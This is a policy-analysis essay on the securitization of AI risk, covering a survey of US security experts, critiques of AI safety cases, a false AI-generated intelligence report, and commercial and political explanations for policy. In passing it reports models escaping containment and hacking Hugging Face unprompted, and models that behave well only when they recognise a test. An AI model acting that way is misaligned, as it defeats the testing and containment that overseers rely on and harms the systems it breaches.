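Framing a risk as a security problem adds an adversary. An official who worries about biological weapons can describe the person who might build one and ask for a test score above which the government should act. Bias in a hiring system is easier to measure than how much a model would help a terrorist. An auditor could send the system 1,000 pairs of applications differing only in the applicant's name and count how often it prefers one name to the other. But this bias involves no attacker and no single moment of disaster. The harm is spread over many people, who may never learn why they were rejected.

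Job losses have no attacker either, and they result largely from the cheaper, faster work that governments and companies want from AI. Concentration of power is awkward to treat as a security threat because the people most able to abuse powerful AI may include the officials and executives who write the rules, and emergency powers would make that danger worse. Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship fits easily into national securitization when the feared dictatorship is Chinese.

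AI companies have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, but dropped it in 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Governments take more interest when the manipulator is foreign. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warns that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A company could use similar abilities to keep its customers talking to a chatbot, but military leaders would be unlikely to treat that as a threat.

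Loss of control only partly fits the security frame, because it may begin without an attacker and researchers disagree about how to measure it. The EU code requires companies to assess it, while the 2026 American threshold covers only cyberattacks.

### What security professionals fear

Some people who work in national security do pay attention to loss of control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports on the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 security practitioners and experts. The team invited 350 people, found through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The survey covered threats, timelines, war and policy, with optional sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons,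 and chemical and biological weapons for those with the right background. All respondents were based in the United States, and people already interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so the results do not represent the whole security establishment.

Respondents ranked their top three AI threats to US national security. The most common choices were:

- misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons (72%);
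- automated disinformation (51%);
- security flaws in AI systems (39%);
- people gradually ceding agency to AI systems (39%).

The last of these is the closest to loss of control, though it describes people handing over decisions rather than a system escaping. In a separate question, respondents estimated how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release misreports the 33% as the share of respondents who expected loss of control.

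Many respondents thought loss of control was fairly likely but did not put it at the top of their list. This may be partly because the question asked about threats to national security, which leads people to think of adversaries. Respondents may also have imagined a loss of control well short of catastrophe, since most put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next 50 years below 1%. The survey closed a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the answers might be different today.

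According to the survey's press release, a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. That majority is 61% of only 56 respondents who gave a definite answer to both underlying questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Many of the others said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk, which is a reasonable answer.

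Some 87% of the security professionals surveyed thought AI could infer sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6% ranked this among their top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a lack of technical expertise may explain part of the gap. That is possible, but respondents could choose only three threats, and they could believe AI has this ability and still rank biological weapons higher.

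They may also have seen inference mainly as an opportunity. Intelligence analysis, chosen by 73%, was one of the two areas where they thought AI could help the government most. Piecing together a foreign officer's movements from advertising data is useful to an intelligence agency, but the same method works on the country's own citizens, as Amodei pointed out in his dispute with the Pentagon. People asked about threats to the nation may not count what its own agencies could do. A ban on AI for mass surveillance was also the least popular restriction in the survey, although 52% still supported it.

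### Khlaaf and Myers West on safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think the AI safety field has made it easier for armed forces to adopt unsafe systems. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, begins with an older meaning of "safety". Engineers who build railway signals or reactor controls try to prevent a particular system from causing harm in a particular setting. They first need to know how much risk society will accept.

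Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods for answering that question for nuclear power. He suggested that a power station's risk should stay below the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate the risks, while the public and its representatives decide which to accept.

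Engineers then turn the accepted risk into a requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once a year and that society will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The safety valve may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. Under the standard that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, this puts the valve in the second-strictest of four classes. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the valve meets the requirement.

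Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with the safety frameworks of AI companies. A company may undertake to show that its model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe", and call the result a safety case, without saying how often a failure would be acceptable or in what use. A military buyer who knows the term from aircraft or reactors could take this as a much stronger assurance than it is. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that general tests of a model have the same weakness. Aviation authorities, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions rather than certifying vehicles in general.

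In their account, two claims made this looser approach acceptable: that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that America is in an arms race with China. Both make the possible loss so large that ordinary accidents seem minor. For example, suppose an official believes that fielding a targeting system early will reduce the chance of losing a war, in which 10 million people would die, by 0.1 percentage points. By that estimate, fielding it early saves 10,000 lives on average, which would justify a system whose errors kill 1,000. Nobody can check the official's estimate, though investigators could count the errors.

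Evidence from 2026 supports the claims about the arms race. In a January memo, Hegseth told the military that moving too slowly was worse than imperfect alignment. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He said he did not want to get in the way of the US lead: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (quoted in Manila Bulletin, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026).

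It is much less clear that warnings about existential risk had the same effect. Hegseth did not appeal to them, and Project Maven, the American military's best-known AI targeting programme, began in 2017, years before companies wrote safety frameworks. Anthropic, whose framework Khlaaf and Myers West criticise, lost its military business partly because it would not let the military use Claude in combat without human supervision. But Amodei signed the extinction statement and has also called for democracies to use AI in their defence, so the same person can make both arguments.

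The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that AI models pose problems that older engineering methods did not have to solve. If a valve fails once in 5,000 tests, engineers can usually expect about the same rate in service. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, which makes the measured failure rate useless. A general-purpose model also has far too many uses for anyone to analyse each one before release. Alignment research and tests of dangerous abilities address these problems. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed the danger from autonomous models as speculative, which is hard to maintain after models broke out of their test environments in 2026.

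This reply does not help an army that wants to know whether a model will identify a target correctly. The army has chosen a specific use and could test for it. Companies also still decide for themselves how much risk to impose on everyone else, and Starr's objection to that does not depend on how the technology works. Several security professionals in the 2026 survey similarly complained that the government cannot independently check the AI systems it buys.

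### Military AI as a neglected risk

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. The report was false, and an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with a large language model. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story in September, relying on unnamed sources. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

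In this incident, a lawful customer used the model under human supervision and believed a wrong answer. No risk in the frameworks quite matches that, since no criminal misused the model and it did not escape or pursue a goal of its own. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that politicians and the press are so focused on rogue AI that hardly anyone asks whether the Defense Department might end humanity.

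He overstates the case a little. Intercepting a Chinese ship might have started a war, but many more decisions would have stood between that war and extinction. People worried about existential risk have not ignored the subject. Russell and colleagues discussed autonomous weapons in their research priorities, and Dafoe listed automated escalation among possible causes of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute also paid for the survey that asked security professionals about AI in nuclear command. The omission is clearer in company frameworks and the AI Act.

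National securitization makes this omission likely, because it treats the country's own armed forces as the protection. A government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to deploy its own quickly. The Pentagon's Maven system already generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses strike damage, according to Defense One (2026). The presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons and adopt frontier models faster.

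China's progress in military AI is hard to establish. In Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), Khlaaf and another expert say that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military at all. That is probably too strong, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese procurement documents that found sustained military interest in AI, and a press investigation into an exchange of Russian combat data for Chinese AI. But these findings are still weak evidence that China is ahead.

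An AI system can mislead a commander without controlling any weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target in Gaza. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. If another program had chosen the target from a faulty translation, the errors would have added up, and an officer who saw only the final recommendation could easily have missed them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern about nuclear weapons. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions does little to stop AI from giving those humans false confidence in what they see.

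Security professionals recognise this danger. In the survey, 62% of respondents put decisions too fast for human command among their top three concerns about military AI in general. Of the 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons, half were worried about integrating AI into command systems and 21% were positive. They most feared an accident caused by a false warning, rather than a deliberate attack.

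Nearly all of them (96%) also said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 56% wanted to ban weapons that kill without human authorisation. In July 2026 a Senate committee approved language to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions but omitted a similar proposal for nuclear targeting, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. A ban on AI-ordered launches would change little for the military if it never planned any, while limits on targeting would affect work it wants to do.

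### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of existential risk research say that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, made this case under a headline telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. The committee's examples of urgent problems were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, so people who want less talk of extinction do not necessarily want more work on bias.

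The claim has several steps, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each one. In one version, warnings about extinction make AI seem more powerful, this attracts investment, and the excitement leaves less room for dealing with current problems. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings attracted money, that alone would not show that work on present harms suffered.

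In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about existential risk change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly from the United States and some from Britain. They randomly assigned participants to groups, one of which read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

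Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The headlines about extinction worked, raising people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | Change | Clear after correcting for multiple tests? |
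|---|---|---|
| Study 1: what AI is capable of causing (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Study 2: how much the harms would matter (1–10) | −0.42 | Just short |
| Study 3: how much the harms would matter (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

The second row is the best evidence for distraction, although the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The third study repeated the measurement with more people and found no drop. In every group, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

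This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

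Her caution is justified because the experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a funder has to divide a limited budget and a minister has to decide which bill Parliament will debate first. Few members of the public choose research topics, and the people who do choose them may respond to donors or security officials whatever voters think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

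Other studies have not settled that question. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but because the review searched specifically for work on existential risk, it cannot show that the researchers would otherwise have studied present harms, or that fewer people were studying them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view to the distraction claim. They argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

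Present and existential risks are also harder to separate than either side often suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems could make other catastrophes more likely by damaging politics and society. The false report about the Chinese ship was an ordinary mistake by an existing system, yet it could have contributed to a war between nuclear powers.

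A better test of distraction would check whether a funder moved money from studies of bias to studies of extinction, or whether a regulator reassigned its inspectors. The British and American institutes offer a rough version of this test. The British institute worked on bias under Sunak, who took the extinction warning seriously, and stopped when Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. Biden wanted tests for both civil rights risks and AI that acts on its own, but Lutnick's priorities included neither. In these cases, concern for present harms coexisted with fear of extinction, but not with the later focus on security and economic growth. However, two countries are a small sample, and a government hostile to regulation might have dropped bias whatever it thought about security.

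## How much of this would have happened anyway?

A good deal of this would probably have happened anyway. AI models became much better at breaking into computers, AI companies acquired valuable products to protect, and new governments took office with different priorities. Each of these changes could have made research more secretive, or moved it towards weapons and cyberattacks, even if nobody had described AI as a threat to a nation's survival.

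The explanations make different predictions about when and where changes should appear.

| Explanation | When changes should come | Where they should come |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization | After an audience with power accepts a warning about an enemy or a threat to survival | Where such warnings succeed, even if the models are the same elsewhere |
| Capability | Soon after models gain a dangerous ability | Wherever similar models are available |
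| Commerce | When a company has a market to protect or a rule to fight | In some companies more than others, whatever their country |
| Politics and institutions | After elections and changes of staff | Along the lines of parties, agencies and legal traditions |

These causes can also work together. A new AI ability may make a general's warning believable, so evidence that capabilities changed the research agenda is not automatically evidence against securitization. The most useful cases are those in which one cause changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

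### More capable models

One such case came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic had an interest in advertising its model, but maintainers repaired these flaws, so they were evidently real.

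Anthropic gave Mythos only to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. Trump signed the order on classified cyber tests on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and CSIS traces the order to Mythos.

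Trump was president before and after the announcement, so a change of government cannot explain his change of policy. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Fear of China also predated that spring, but a model with these abilities was new.

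Capability explains the government's response less well. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump called off an earlier signing on 21 May after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's concern that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. The leaked draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the order Trump signed twelve days after the call gave it 30. Models did not become less dangerous in that time, so capability cannot explain why the review period shrank.

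The dispute also shows that national security arguments could support either tighter or looser control. Bessent's faction wanted the order because of what frontier models could do to American computer systems, while its opponents thought any delay would help China. Tighter control therefore doesn't always follow when officials talk about security.

The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is weaker evidence that AI capability drove policy than its timing suggests. Revell (2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face systems*) reported on 23 July that officials were following the incident. Less than two weeks later, the White House had completed its framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But Trump's order had already required the framework and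 set its deadline, so the breach did not cause it. The breach may have affected the framework's content, but outsiders cannot check because the text was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions…*, Lawfare).

The June order covers what a model could do for an attacker, but in the breach, OpenAI's models broke into a real company without anyone asking them to. The companies signed a voluntary accord in September, though one might have expected a binding rule on containment if danger alone set priorities.

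The capability explanation is weakest for the early years. The US National Security Commission on AI warned about China between 2018 and 2021, and the chip controls came nearly two months before ChatGPT. The language models of that period were of little use to an attacker. Officials may have foreseen what later models would do, and they would have been largely right. But an explanation based on expected abilities must also cover why officials believed that forecast and why they thought the answer was to stay ahead of China. Securitizing moves are one possible reason, and ordinary military planning is another.

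### Products worth protecting

When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more for the time being, though he expected safety to become more important later. Neither reason involved China or any other state.

A comparison with GPT-2 supports Sutskever's ranking. In 2019 OpenAI described how it had built GPT-2 but held back the full model, as a company worried about how people would use it might do. In 2023, four months after ChatGPT had shown how much a language model could be worth, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but kept its methods secret, which fits a worry about competitors better. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a company that feared others would build powerful models carelessly would also want to hide its methods.

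The pattern of which companies release their model weights fits a commercial explanation better than one based on country. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, under the same American government and laws as OpenAI. Meta made its money from advertising, so it lost less revenue by giving a model away. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, although Chinese leaders describe AI as a strategic technology. A company that is trying to catch up can gain users and a reputation by publishing, whereas a leader that publishes mostly helps its rivals.

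Companies also had commercial reasons to talk about security. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. Much of his evidence comes from March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Four companies' submissions combined claims about security with requests that would have helped their businesses:

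| Company | Claim about security or rivalry | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and state laws could weaken national security | A voluntary partnership with the federal government |
| Google | Policy will decide the outcome of a global competition | A federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is trying to build powerful dual-use systems, and authoritarian governments are courting American AI companies | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, but also a government able to test any powerful model |
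| Amazon | National security is best served by dynamism and open markets | Policies that encourage both |

Abiri selected these passages to make a legal argument and did not count how often companies used security language or compare it with their other reasons. The companies were also replying to a government that had already made "global AI dominance" its goal, and Google repeated the phrase in its submission. The submissions are good evidence that companies found security language useful, but they don't show that the companies introduced it.

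The change in Altman's position suggests that the audience mattered too. In May 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he asked a Senate committee for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The committee's chairman wanted to beat China by avoiding "European-style regulations". OpenAI had more to lose from strict rules by then, but the government had also changed.

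Security arguments did not always get the industry what it wanted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The warning was a securitizing move in support of deregulation, and the Senate, the audience whose approval was needed, rejected the ban.

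Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. In July 2023 its regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI, though they kept security assessments and strict controls on content. He admits this evidence is more circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see how Beijing makes decisions. Competition with the United States may have been the reason, but lobbying by Chinese companies or a wish for economic growth could also explain the change.

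Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is harder to explain by commercial motives. The company kept Mythos Preview off the general market, committed up to $100 million in free use for defenders, and had already lost its Pentagon business over two restrictions. It still stood to gain commercially, since partners would later pay for access and the announcement was excellent publicity. In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Officials therefore received evidence of a new capability and a securitizing move in the same document, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

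### Different governments, different institutions

Some changes came soon after elections. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute less than five months later. AI models had not changed nearly enough in that time to explain either decision.

Trump's way of governing may also explain some measures that look like securitization. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) sees the June order as a continuation of government by broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rule-making, not as a real shift. This is compatible with Cameron's view, because a president can change his goals without changing how he pursues them. The Center for American Progress argues that the June export controls on Anthropic's models turned a voluntary framework into something close to compulsory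 licensing. No official had treated an AI model like this before, but Trump had already used emergency powers for other purposes, including tariffs. Measures that are exceptional for AI may therefore be fairly normal for this president, which would make them weaker evidence that people accepted AI as a threat to survival.

Longer-lasting institutions should produce differences between countries even when the technology is similar. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such differences in official documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dated from 2023 to 2025. Their examples are the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They treated common phrases as single terms and recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. To measure how closely two terms x and y belong together,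 they used this formula:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

P(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means neither appears without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows and "health" in 50. They would appear together in 5 by chance. If they appear together in 20, the score is about 0.35.

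Guo and Zhang then built a network of 50 terms for each place. They counted each term's links and identified influential terms, meaning those linked to other influential terms.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Most influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified body (an organisation that checks products) | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
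| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |

They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. On this view, the three governments use the same words for different things, which is partly why their efforts to cooperate fail.

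The European result looks solid. "Health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety", as one would expect from product law. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 overlapping windows, the number a single mention produces, so the claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property seems to rest on a sentence or two. "Finance" is among the most influential American terms, although the documents mention it only six times. "Security" appears only 25 times, and the 2024 memorandum on AI and national security alone would probably have contained more mentions than that. The set of American documents therefore seems to leave out the agencies most concerned with enemies.

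Guo and Zhang also overstate the importance of *anquan*. They call it a "super-node" that bridges technical and political terms, but it has 14 links, as many as "safety" has in the other two networks. Bridging is usually measured by how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, and on that measure *anquan* scores 0.05 and "algorithm" scores 0.29. Chinese officials can't avoid combining safety with security here, because *anquan* means both.

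As Guo and Zhang acknowledge, official texts may differ from what governments do, and their study covers only a short period. It does not track framings over time, so it cannot test whether they changed after a new model or an election. It also does not test whether AI was securitized, because Guo and Zhang assume that it was and examine what each government did next. The type of document also affects the results, because a law about selling products will mention certification more often than a diplomatic initiative.

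Comparing the United States, the EU and China makes it unlikely that technology determines the framing. Europeans could use most of the same models as Americans in those years, and Chinese companies were building similar ones, yet the EU wrote about certification and China wrote about stability. But the three did not face quite the same problem. American companies built most of the leading models, so Washington could restrict a model before release in a way that Brussels could not.

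### Whether openness protects research

Commercial AI might be hard to securitize because so many people know it well. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) distinguishes "low" artificial general intelligence, which companies sell to the public, from "high" systems that states build for war and intelligence gathering. The argument relies on a psychological theory that people think about distant things in abstract terms and familiar things in concrete ones. Few people have seen a rival's secret military system, so an official can describe it as a threat to civilisation without much contradiction. A researcher who works with a commercial model every day knows where it fails, and may find the same warning about that model unconvincing.

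Max says this resistance would weaken if models came close to giving a decisive military advantage, if governments moved advanced work into classified programmes, or if rivalry between countries made people more willing to believe in threats. Max counts the 2022 chip controls as a case where officials succeeded in turning ordinary trade into a security matter.

The paper offers no data, and the events of 2026 fit its argument only in part. Industry did resist the June order, and the government left openly published models out of its framework. But it may have done so only because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Familiarity also did not make Anthropic's staff less worried about Mythos. They knew the model best and were the first to warn about it, much as the heads of leading companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Max could reply that Mythos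 met the first condition. But an argument with three such exceptions can fit nearly any outcome.

Max's main example is also out of date. Drawing on a 2020 study, the paper uses trade and energy links between the EU and Russia to show that practical cooperation can survive a political crisis. Most of those links broke after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If the comparison holds for AI, cooperation between researchers may survive a long period of distrust and then end quickly.

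The second condition is the most useful part of the argument. Researchers who can examine a model or read a test can say that officials are exaggerating or are not worried enough. Once the tests are classified, most researchers can no longer make either criticism. Secrecy that began for commercial reasons would have the same effect, so OpenAI's decision in 2023 may have made later security claims harder to check, even though security was not its main reason.

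### What each explanation leaves over

AI models' growing capabilities explain the timing of the June 2026 order and its focus on cyberattacks. They also explain why the British institute published more on both hacking and misaligned models. They do not explain why American officials were so worried about an AI race before 2022, why they classified the tests, or why the NSA's director rather than a civilian official decides which models need special handling. They also do not explain the loss of interest in bias, since better models did not eliminate it.

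Commercial motives explain most of the secrecy about how companies build their models, and much of the industry's talk about China when it wanted lighter rules. They explain little of the government's own secrecy, since smaller companies wanted to read the framework. They also don't easily explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, unless the company expected its reputation to be worth more than the business it lost.

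Politics explains the sudden reversals, such as the end of Biden's reporting rules and the narrower remits of the American and British AI institutes. Institutions help explain why Brussels wrote about certification while Washington argued about a race. Neither explains the policies that stayed the same. Biden and Trump disagreed about regulation, civil rights and the purpose of the American institute, but both gave the NSA a role in testing frontier models and put staying ahead of China near the centre of their AI policy.
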